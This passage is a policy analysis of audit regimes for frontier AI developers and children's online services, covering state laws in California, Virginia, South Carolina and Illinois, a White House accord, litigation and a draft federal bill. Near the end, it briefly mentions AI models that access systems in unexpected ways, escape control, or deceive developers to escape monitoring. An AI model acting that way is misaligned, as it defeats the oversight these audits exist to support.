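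To register, an auditor gives its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services, the California laws under which it audits, and a standard operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it applies, such as those of ISO, NIST or the accountancy bodies, and explain any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor also pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the cost of running the scheme.

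| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Recognised IVO | Registered AI auditor |
| Must an auditor have it? | No | Yes, for covered audits from January 1, 2029 |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No |
| Does the state judge competence first? | Yes, against criteria it has yet to write | The statute sets no entry test |
| Agency's deadline | January 1, 2028, for the rules | January 1, 2029, for the registry |
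| Sanction for misconduct | Suspension or loss of recognition | Removal, and referral to the attorney general |

The state will thus assess the competence only of auditors who volunteer to be assessed. Under AB 1405, the people on an audit must together have the skills it requires, but the agency does not check this before issuing a registration number. The registry must include a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but some clients will probably treat it as one.

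The conduct rules are the strongest part of the law. An auditor may not audit its own work, including any control it designed or ran for the client. A firm therefore could not write a developer's framework and audit it a few months later, as Illinois seems to allow. No one may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on its audit, whereas the evaluators' own independence standard did not cover pending job offers. Anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while at the client must wait 12 months before joining the audit.

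An auditor can still apply for a job with a client days after finishing its audit. An earlier version of the legislation would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that rule. The rule would have made leniency less tempting, but it would also have discouraged some experts from becoming auditors, because most of the other jobs in the field are at the developers.

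In some respects, AB 1405 requires the audit report to cover more than Illinois does. The auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gap in the evidence or access it had. If a developer let the auditor read test results only on its premises and without taking notes, readers of the report should learn of it. The auditor must also suggest measures for each deficiency, where appropriate. But the report goes to the client, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

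Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. They must also follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors have plenty of standards for checking who had access to a computer system but almost none for testing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, so the duty to follow standards currently adds little where the risks are greatest.

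The law treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. It deems them to meet its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own professional code and attestation standards and their reports cover the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This arrangement uses an existing regulator and keeps accounting firms from having to follow two sets of rules. But accountancy's ethics rules were not designed for AI, and the board will need outside help to judge whether an audit team understood what it was testing.

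### Which audits the registry will cover

SB 53 requires no audit, so AB 1405 may at first govern few frontier audits. But it could cover some Illinois audits, because a developer can use one framework for both states. An auditor who checks in San Francisco whether staff follow that framework is also examining controls the developer needs to comply with SB 53. If AB 1405 covers such an audit, the auditor would have to register in California from 2029 and keep its working documents for ten years, which would limit the developer's ability to stop the auditor from taking notes.

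The auditor could cite another clause, under which the law does not affect audits required by any other statute that took effect first. The Illinois duty starts a year before the registry, but it is unclear whether the clause covers another state's statutes. The agency should settle this in its regulations.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, raised early concerns about AB 1405, noting that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*). By August 2025 it opposed the bill outright, as its letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee shows (Business Software Alliance (2025)). The cost objection has little force against the enacted law, which does not require anyone to buy an audit. The industry's immaturity is a better argument against an entry test than against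 a registry, since a list of auditors and their methods would help the state learn what a test should cover.

### Virginia studies a licence

Virginia's HB 797, as introduced in January 2026, would have let IVOs apply to the state's technology agency for a licence, with an advisory board to help the agency license and audit them, according to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks the state's politics. The legislature cut the bill back to a study and passed it 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the IVO model.

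The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organizations is feasible. The commission must consider the risks of AI used in Virginia, whether those risks are measurable, what standards and methods exist, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. It must study licensing, and which agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

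The act allows the commission to conclude that a licensing framework isn't feasible, although the Transparency Coalition describes it as an order to recommend licensing legislation and expects a bill in early 2027. It makes sense to ask whether the risks can be measured before licensing people to measure them. A licence would be a stronger step than California's registry because the state could refuse to grant one.

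### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

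The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that monitors them, an independent audit, and oversight by the board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and as leaving room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

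The original accord had no dates. After a meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House published some, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
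| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

All of these commitments are voluntary. Stan points out that they set no date for finishing the audits, so a company that signs a contract on December 30 meets the deadline even if the work starts a year later. The published commitments also don't specify audit criteria or require a public report.

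Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order. Those standards are internal, so the six companies may write six different ones. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House on the purpose of the controls, which is to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access is an important danger, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but a framework under the state laws has to cover much more.

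The public evidence on how well companies kept their 2023 pledges to the White House is discouraging. A company that ignores the new accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no penalty under the accord itself. The accord's main benefit may be practice, since signatories subject to the Illinois Act could spend 2027 learning what an audit involves.

Congress could make some of this binding. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a US House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

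### An auditor of auditors

None of these measures provides for routine checks of completed audits. In American accounting, the PCAOB has made such checks since the Enron scandal. It is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States, and must follow auditing standards that the PCAOB writes and the SEC approves. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from these audits, and is funded mostly by a levy on listed companies.

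In 2023, inspectors concluded that the auditor had gathered too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. Even so, a mature profession still does a good deal of poor work despite detailed standards and two decades of inspection, and a new profession without them is unlikely to do better.

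Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The nonprofit could revise its standards as fast as the industry changes and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the standards, which would make them legitimate. They also want the AI evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to test cybersecurity without expertise in biology. And they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analyses of how good the audits and auditors are.

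Specialties make sense, because no small firm can cover biology, hacking, corporate governance and the security of model weights. Firms could also form consortia, as the same paper suggests. Letting the field accredit its own auditors is riskier. Its members know best what good work looks like, but they hire from one another, share funders, and might hesitate to expel a colleague. Government approval of the standards would only partly solve this, because someone would still have to enforce them.

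California's laws contain parts of this model. The agency can remove an auditor from either list, but under AB 1405 it investigates only after someone reports a violation. It is not obvious who would report a lenient audit, since the developer is happy with it, the public has not seen the files, and the auditor does not want to report itself. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and they may be the only people with both the knowledge and a reason to speak. Inspectors who reopened files without waiting for a complaint would be much more likely to find an audit that had missed an untested model.

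An AI version of the PCAOB would have few audits to inspect. If ten developers fall under the Illinois Act, the board could re-examine part of every audit each year. But its inspectors would need the same scarce skills as the auditors, and each one it hired would leave one fewer expert to carry out audits.

### Whether a mandate creates the profession

Supporters of the Illinois Act expect that requiring audits will create a supply of auditors. Without a legal duty, few developers buy compliance audits, so few firms train people to do them, and legislators then conclude that nobody can do the work. A fixed start date breaks this cycle. Auditors also need real cases to write good standards, and a commission can't get those cases by studying the matter in the abstract.

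Experience with the DSA supports part of the argument, as it suggests that a mandate can attract auditors before standards are agreed. Accounting firms did most of the first audits, but they had no agreed criteria for assessing compliance with the broad duties on systemic risk.

It may not bring in many specialists either, because the market is small. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, the Illinois market would be worth $10 million a year. Enron alone paid Andersen two and a half times that for its audit in 2000. A large accounting firm might assign existing staff to the work and hire a few consultants instead of training a new kind of auditor. More mandates would help, and so would a standard that let one audit satisfy several of them. SB 813 requires the agency to avoid duplicate obligations where practicable, including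 by accepting audits done for similar requirements.

Public money is another way to build capacity. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support a market for assessments through grants and competitions, and to build up government evaluators. Grants would let people train before the first mandatory audits. Government evaluators could check commercial auditors' claims about a model, provided the state paid enough to keep its evaluators.

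Starting early risks creating false credibility. Customers and legislators may take a clean report on a vague framework as proof that the models are safe, and ask fewer questions as a result. Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that auditing could devolve into a "checkbox exercise". A weak audit could then leave the public worse off than no audit, especially if it came from a state-recognised organisation.

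The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but only under conditions that AI does not yet meet. Assessors need tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and they need to anticipate how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. They also need some agreement on which risks matter and how those risks arise. The organisation adds that even good methods need careful regulatory design.

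Tests should improve with practice, and misuse should become easier to predict after years of incident reports. But auditors can't settle from experience which risks matter, because that depends on how much danger the public should accept. If legislators don't set that level, developers will set it in their frameworks, and auditors will check companies against it.

That is a stronger reason to limit what the first audits claim than to delay them. An auditor in 2028 will not need a new standard to determine whether a developer tested each model before release. To address whether the tests were hard enough, the auditor could describe what the testers did, compare it with other developers' published methods, and state that no agreed pass mark exists. AB 1405's rule on disclosing an audit's limitations takes a similar approach, and Illinois could encourage such disclosure through guidance before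 the first reports arrive.

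## Public audit reports under South Carolina's design code for minors

South Carolina required audits without waiting for audit standards or a register of auditors. Its design code took effect on February 5, 2026, the day the governor signed it, and requires companies to publish an independent auditor's report by July 1 each year, starting in 2026. Companies had 146 days to publish their first report, while Illinois gave AI developers about nineteen months.

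A design code regulates how companies build online services that children use, for example whether a video app may start the next clip by itself. In *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State to Enact an Age-Appropriate Design Code*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, counts five states with such codes. The others are California, Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont. LexBlog lists an independent audit among the requirements unique to South Carolina.

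### Who must publish a report

The code applies to companies that do business in the state, control how they use customers' personal data, and are reasonably likely to have users under 18. To be covered, a company must also have more than $25 million in yearly revenue, handle data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or get at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

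A company counts as likely to have minors among its users if it directs its service to children under 13 or knows that a particular user is a minor. Under the text published by the South Carolina General Assembly, knowledge includes inferences, so a video site that labels an account "aged 13 to 17" for its advertisers can't tell the attorney general that it doesn't know the user's age.

The code covers far more companies than the Illinois Act does. Nebraska and Vermont exempt services that can show minors are only a small share of their audience, but South Carolina has no such exemption, according to Goodwin's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code Is Now in Force* (2026). One known minor may therefore be enough. The code's definition of an online service expressly includes AI-based services, so a chatbot company that meets a size test and knows that one of its users is 15 has to hire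 an auditor. *South Carolina's broad Age-Appropriate Design Code to affect array of companies* (Hughes, 2026) reported in May 2026 that companies with no experience of children's online rules were preparing audits.

### Nine elements, mostly descriptions

The report must contain a "detailed description" of the service as it pertains to minors. Section 39-80-70 then lists nine elements. One concerns "covered design features", features that encourage minors to use a service more often or for longer, such as infinite scroll, streaks, push notifications and visible counts of likes.

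| Required element | What the report must contain | A test the code does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the service | A description | None needed |
| How likely minors are to use it | An estimate | Checking the estimate against a sample of users |
| Reports of harm from parents, minors and schools | The number and types, and an assessment of how the company handled them, "if known" | Following individual reports from complaint to outcome |
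| Minors' personal data | Whether, how and why the company collects or processes it | Recording what the app actually transmits |
| Safety design, privacy protections and parental tools | A description of what the company has adopted | Trying to get around them as a child would |
| Covered design features | Whether and how the company uses them | Checking that they stay off after a user opts out |
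| Requests to see, correct or delete a minor's data | A description of the process | Making a request and checking that the data is gone |
| Age checks | The methods | Measuring how often they are wrong |
| Algorithms | A description | Seeing what they recommend to a child's account |

Only the element on reports of harm requires the auditor to assess anything. Even there, the words "if known" excuse a company that kept poor records.

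Suppose a video app estimates users' ages from their selfies. The auditor could cover age checks by describing the software. The nine elements don't require the auditor to find out whether the software mistakes minors for adults, even if it does so for a quarter of 15-year-olds. That error rate matters more than the description, because a general-audience app only has to turn on the code's default protections for users it knows are minors.

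The rules on how auditors work are more demanding than the list. Auditors must follow "inspection and consultation practices" designed to make the report comprehensive and accurate, and must consult experts on how minors use such services. The company must cooperate fully and give auditors access to the information and operations they need. Access to operations could let an auditor watch moderators handle reports of harm, whereas the Illinois Act grants access only to "materials".

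The company must publish the finished report and send it to the attorney general, who must post it in a prominent place on his website. The code has no rule on redactions, whereas Illinois lets AI developers remove trade secrets from their audit reports and the DSA lets platforms remove confidential information. Goodwin expects companies to worry about trade secrets. Future of Privacy Forum's *Paradigm Shift in the Palmetto State* also predicts this concern, particularly about the descriptions of algorithms. Because the whole report becomes public, a company has a reason to prefer an auditor who writes little.

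### Whether this is an audit

Sidley's *South Carolina Takes a Hard Line on Age-Appropriate Design* (2026) calls the requirement an annual independent compliance audit, while Goodwin calls it a "descriptive public report". The code uses the word "auditor" but never "audit".

Goodwin's phrase fits the text better. Auditors need not say whether the company complied with the code. For example, the code requires services to offer minors a way to block notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An auditor would have to list that tool if the company had adopted it, but would not have to report a violation if the company hadn't. Auditors also need not recommend improvements, explain their methods or disclose conflicts of interest, all of which Illinois requires in some form. South Carolina clearly requires the equivalent of only the first part of a SOC 2 report, an accurate description of the service.

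The code doesn't define "independent" either, and it doesn't stop an auditor from reporting on a parental tool that its own firm designed. PRIVO's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Code Design Audits & Public Reports* advertises audits "to support your online service to meet the requirements" of the law. A firm that helps a client comply may therefore be describing its own work in the audit report.

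Still, the code gives a diligent auditor enough access for a real audit. An auditor who has to be accurate can't just copy the company's policies. If the company says its app blocks night-time notifications for minors by default, the obvious way to check is to open an account as a 14-year-old and wait until after 10 p.m. An auditor who checks every claim this way will have tested many of the protections. But the code also lets a less diligent auditor submit only a description, and the company chooses the auditor.

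Publishing the reports also lets outsiders evaluate what the auditor only described. Sidley warns that plaintiffs' lawyers and regulators elsewhere may read them. A parents' group could also compare the listed protections with the design code, or test them on a phone.

### Why the state did not ask companies to assess themselves

*The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (California Legislature, 2022) instead required a company to write a data protection impact assessment before offering a new service that children were likely to use. The assessment had to cover how the service could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and how the company planned to reduce the risk.

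Maryland, like California, requires companies to assess themselves. Companies in both states keep the assessments and show them to regulators only on request, according to BBB National Programs' *How South Carolina's AADC Law Stands Apart*. California's law kept the assessments confidential even after the state received them, according to the copy published by WFA.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking California's assessment requirement. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment right not to speak because it made companies "opine on potential harm to children", a phrase NetChoice (2026) quotes in its motion against the South Carolina code. In the court's view, the requirement turned companies into "censors for the State", because they would have had to judge whether lawful content might hurt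 a child and then plan to reduce the danger, most easily by hiding the content.

The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating parents and children, and enforcing existing criminal law. The assessments were confidential, but compelled speech can violate the First Amendment even if only the government receives it.

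South Carolina's bill dates from December 2024, a few months after that ruling. The Future of Privacy Forum says the state replaced self-assessments with audits, apparently to avoid the constitutional problems in California and Maryland. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the code doesn't include the legislature's reasons.

### Whether an outside author solves the problem

One argument for the South Carolina approach is that the auditor writes the report, so the company doesn't have to discuss whether its app harms children.

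This argument is weaker than it looks because, under the code, the company "must issue" the report. The Constitution can also protect a business from having to distribute someone else's message. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not force a utility to send out a critic's newsletter with its bills. However, listed companies have had to file an auditor's opinion on their accounts since the 1930s. South Carolina could avoid most of the difficulty by having auditors send their reports directly to the attorney general, who already has to post them.

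In the South Carolina Attorney General's *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's lawyers defend the reports without relying on the auditor's role. They argue that companies need not express any opinion and "must simply describe" how they comply. They compare the reports with those that doctors file about tuberculosis patients and lobbyists file with the state's ethics commission, and argue that if the audit reports were unconstitutional, many ordinary reporting duties would be too.

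This is a better argument. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts have been lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Most of the nine elements seem to fit that description. For example, whether an app uses infinite scroll is a factual matter that few people would dispute.

NetChoice (2026) replies that the reports compel non-commercial speech, which would rule out the lenient standard. It also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit found that another Californian reporting law was probably unconstitutional. That law made social media companies report on how they moderated controversial kinds of content. NetChoice argues that strict scrutiny applies when a state forces a company to explain its views on politically charged subjects and how it applies its policies. But describing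 infinite scroll doesn't require a company to take a political position. The required assessment of how a company handled reports of harm is closer to an opinion, particularly if those reports concern posts about suicide or sexuality.

The part of the code most like an audit is therefore also the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The code has a severability clause, so a judge could strike down that part and leave the rest in place.

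The litigation also gives each side a reason to misdescribe the reports. NetChoice calls them "intrusive third-party audits", which makes the burden on companies sound heavier, while the state plays down how much they require. If the state wins because the reports only describe companies' protections, the attorney general may find it awkward to insist later that auditors test whether those protections work.

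### NetChoice's lawsuit

The bill passed its final recorded votes in both chambers without opposition. NetChoice, an association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, urged Governor Henry McMaster to veto it, then sued Attorney General Alan Wilson on February 9, 2026 (NetChoice, 2026). The judge granted the governor's request to join the case as a defendant, according to *S.C. Governor's Bid To Intervene Granted In NetChoice Social Media Law Challenge* (Mealey's, 2026).

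On March 9 NetChoice asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the code while the case continues. Besides its free speech claim, NetChoice argues that the code is too vague, conflicts with federal law, burdens interstate commerce and gave companies no time to comply. The last complaint seems fair, because the code's many design rules applied from the day the governor signed it, though companies had until July to produce their reports.

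The state answered on April 6, partly by questioning whether NetChoice may bring the case, arguing that its members build their services differently and a court would need to hear from individual companies. The state also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down a whole law for violating free speech. A challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant* (2026) supports the state on this point and argues that NetChoice has not come close to meeting the standard. However, EPIC's detailed argument concerns personalised feeds, which vary from company to company.

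The reporting duty varies less. NetChoice argued in its April 20 reply that every report is compelled speech, so there are no harmless applications to weigh against the harmful ones. This argument answers the objection based on *Moody* fairly well, but it doesn't settle whether compelling this kind of speech is unlawful.

A district judge blocked the whole California code again in March 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice Wins Order Blocking California Website Safety Law*, 2025). A year later, the Ninth Circuit threw out most of that order (Reuters, *US appeals court voids most of injunction against California children's online safety*, 2026). Goodwin explains that the restrictions on data use and manipulative design stayed blocked because terms such as "well-being" and "best interests" were too vague.

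South Carolina lists specific harms instead, such as compulsive use and identity theft, which may help it in court. Goodwin adds that the code says the content a minor views cannot by itself establish a violation, but the enacted text says only that services need not stop users from deliberately searching for content. South Carolina is in a different federal circuit, so its judge may find the Ninth Circuit's rulings persuasive but doesn't have to follow them.

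The judge had not ruled on the injunction by July 31, when Sidley published its analysis, and no later ruling is known. The code was therefore in force when the first deadline for reports passed.

### The first reports

There is little public evidence of what companies filed. Sidley reports that the attorney general set up a webpage to receive the reports and gave no sign of pausing enforcement, but it doesn't mention any submitted reports. Web searches don't turn up a posted report either, though search engines may not index the attorney general's page. It is still unclear how many reports companies filed, which auditors wrote them and how thoroughly those auditors tested anything.

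At least two organisations that know children's privacy well offered to do the audits, so South Carolina did not have to create a new profession. PRIVO has run a programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission under the federal children's privacy law since 2004. The other, BBB National Programs, runs self-regulation schemes for businesses.

The schedule limited what even a good auditor could find. BBB National Programs' *South Carolina AADC Compliance* recommended hiring an auditor in March or April and completing the fieldwork and report between April and June. The auditor would have full access to design systems, algorithm documents and reports of harm. Three months is enough to describe an app and test its settings, but the first reports could not show whether the code's protections worked over a full year because they had been in force for less than five months by the deadline.

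### What this could mean for audits of AI developers

The main briefs in the South Carolina case don't discuss audits of frontier AI developers, so any lesson about those audits is an inference. A developer challenging the AI laws on free speech grounds might have a better case against the disclosure duties than against the audit. The disclosure duties make a developer explain in its own words how it assesses catastrophic risk, which is closer to making it "opine" on harm than having an outsider check whether staff tested a model before using it.

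Even the AI laws' disclosure duties look easier to defend than California's assessments, which required companies to judge whether lawful posts and videos could harm children. The AI laws mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and few people would call a plan to prevent these censorship. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois Act, so a challenge would probably have to come from another developer or a trade association.

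Some parts of the Illinois audit could be more vulnerable than others. The dates on which staff tested each model are facts, but whether the developer "substantially complied" is partly a judgment, although the auditor makes it rather than the developer. The developer must also publish its own summary of the findings, so it has to describe in its own words a report it may disagree with. Illinois could reduce that risk by having the auditor write the summary and the state publish it.

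Legislators worried about free speech need not copy South Carolina in requiring auditors only to describe what a company does. Many facts about how a safety process performed are as neutral as a description of it. For example, "Staff tested nine of eleven models on time" expresses no opinion about AI. South Carolina could likewise have required auditors to report how often an age check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, or what share of deletion requests a company completed. *X Corp.* suggests some caution about figures that depend on a contested category such as hate speech, but the date of a safety test raises no such problem.

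## What follows from an audit report

Suppose an Illinois auditor reports in early 2029 that a developer materially deviated from its own framework because staff widely used an untested model during 2028. Once the developer has published the redacted report and sent it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, the Illinois Act sets out no further steps. The two offices don't have to reply, and the developer doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, though it must still follow its framework.

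### From a finding to a penalty

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for the missing test. Section 25 of the Act, in the text from the Illinois General Assembly, lists five violations for which a large frontier developer can be penalized: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, not having the audit done, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not complying with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, with a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

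A material deviation reported by an auditor is not on the list of violations, so it is only evidence of one. The developer broke the law when staff started using the untested model, whether or not an auditor noticed. The attorney general would still have to prove the breach in court, where the developer could argue that the auditor misread the framework. The attorney general's office would start from the redacted report. The Act adds no power to demand documents, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers or on the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit.

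A favourable report doesn't protect the developer from penalties. The auditor has to say only whether the developer "substantially complied", but the penalty clause has no such qualifier, and nothing in the Act makes a favourable opinion a defence. A developer could be penalised even for finishing a test four days late, though the penalty would presumably be small.

The audit also matters under the rule against false statements. The developer may have written on its website in 2028 that it tests every model before wide use. If its managers reasonably believed this, the good-faith exception protects them. They can't reasonably believe it after reading the audit report, so repeating the claim would probably be a new violation. It is less clear whether the $3 million limit would then apply, because the Act doesn't define a later violation. A court might require an earlier judgment against the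 company, or it might count each untested model separately.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest first penalty is less than a day's revenue. The DSA's 6% limit would allow a fine of $30 million for the same company. Section 25 also doesn't let the attorney general ask a court to stop the company from using the model. Embarrassment before customers and investors may therefore matter more than the penalty. In Gujarat, most of the fall in pollution came from the plants most exposed to the regulator's penalties, which suggests that accurate reports have less effect where penalties are weak.

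### The same report in other lawsuits

Someone harmed by the untested model can't sue under the Illinois Act, which creates no private right of action. But section 30 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so they could sue for negligence and use the published report as evidence. The report would help show that the company was careless, but not that a test would have revealed the danger, which the injured person would also have to prove. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, but no court has decided whether this Act counts as a safety statute. Investors might also sue if the company had told them that it followed its framework.

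Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may serve as evidence in investigations and lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court if their purpose was legal advice.

Privilege is unlikely to protect the yearly audit, because the auditor isn't giving legal advice and the developer has to publish most of the report. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield a financial auditor's working papers from tax investigators, partly because an auditor of public companies owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. Some states protect accountants' papers more. Privilege also never covers the underlying facts. If an access log shows that staff started using the model on March 3, telling a lawyer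 doesn't make that date privileged.

Redacting an audit report doesn't fully protect a developer in court. A journalist can't get the full report through a public-records request, but a plaintiff can ask a court to make the developer hand it over, usually under an order that limits who may read it.

A developer could have its lawyers commission a trial audit before the official one. If the lawyers need the results to give legal advice, their report may stay privileged even if it reveals that a test was missed. The Act doesn't say whether the official auditor may see privileged material. Sharing the report with the auditor could end the privilege, so most developers would probably withhold it. This does little harm if the auditor can tell from the access logs that the test was missed, but more if the company's only honest analysis of why it was missed is in its lawyers' files.

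The risk of lawsuits also gives the developer a reason to argue over wording. If an auditor writes that "4,000 employees used a model that nobody had tested, contrary to the framework", the attorney general could copy that sentence into a complaint. The auditor could instead write that "the timing of one assessment did not fully align with internal expectations", which few jurors would find alarming. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may accept the second version. The Act requires an explanation of each material deviation but sets no standard for how plain it must be. Requiring a table that lists when each model was tested and when wide access to it began would leave much less room to soften the findings.

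### Legal protection for developers and auditors

Legislators could encourage frank reports by protecting audited developers from lawsuits, as early versions of California's SB 813 would have done. The objection is that liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no auditor has thought of. A protected developer only needs to satisfy the auditor. If the auditor misses something, the people harmed bear the loss, even though they had no say in choosing the auditor.

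A narrower protection would reduce the state's penalty without changing victims' rights. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. It excludes violations that companies find through monitoring the law already requires. A similar policy in Illinois would reduce the penalty for a developer that found the missing test in March and told the attorney general, but not for one that waited for the auditor to find it. Section 25 bases penalties only on severity, so the legislature might have to add prompt correction as a factor.

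Auditors have a stronger case for liability protection than developers do. An audit firm that earns a $200,000 profit on a $1 million fee could face a billion-dollar claim after a catastrophe. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of losing such a claim is an expected loss of $100,000, half the firm's profit, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover it. Small specialist firms might refuse the work.

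Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would make a federally licensed auditor immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could recover nothing from the auditor, even if it knew its report was false. The bill's definition of misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Some of that law's wording was apparently copied by mistake, because a victim suing an AI auditor would have to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions the immunity but not the exception.

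This seems too generous, because it removes much of the loss that would deter a self-interested auditor from leniency. An auditor who lied could still lose its licence, which would ruin a specialist firm but might barely hurt a large accounting firm. Capping damages at a multiple of the audit fee would keep the work insurable while still making careless auditors pay. Legislators could also protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over harsh findings made in good faith, since fear of being sued discourages honesty. The Illinois Act neither caps damages nor protects auditors from such lawsuits.

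### When a federal regime can replace the state's

Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply through federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that the state's emergency management agency decides are eligible. To be eligible, they must aim to control catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act, and their standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent or stricter. They must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

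Because of the audit condition, a federal copy of California's SB 53 would not qualify. The White House accord includes audits, but it is voluntary and has no published audit criteria, so it probably would not qualify either.

A developer that chooses a qualifying federal regime declares this to the agency, and Illinois then treats it as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates the Illinois Act, but the penalty clause doesn't list this violation, so the attorney general might have to show that the same conduct was also one of the five listed failures.

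The draft Great American AI Act would easily meet the audit condition but might fail the incident condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. The draft's definition of these incidents also leaves out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape monitoring. However, Section 17 would matter little if the draft became law, because the draft would override much of the Illinois Act.

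### A federal audit in exchange for state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4, 2026. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and receive their reports.

| | Illinois Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Yearly | Every six months |
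| What the auditor assesses | Compliance and internal controls | The same, and whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
| What the auditor may see | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
| Government access to the full report | No clear right | Yes, for the federal center |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Federal summaries of findings across audits |
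| Response to a bad finding | None required | Within 30 days, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether it is adequate |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The US attorney general, and state ones who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation, counting each day separately |
| Can the penalty action also seek a court order to comply? | Not under the penalty clause | Yes |

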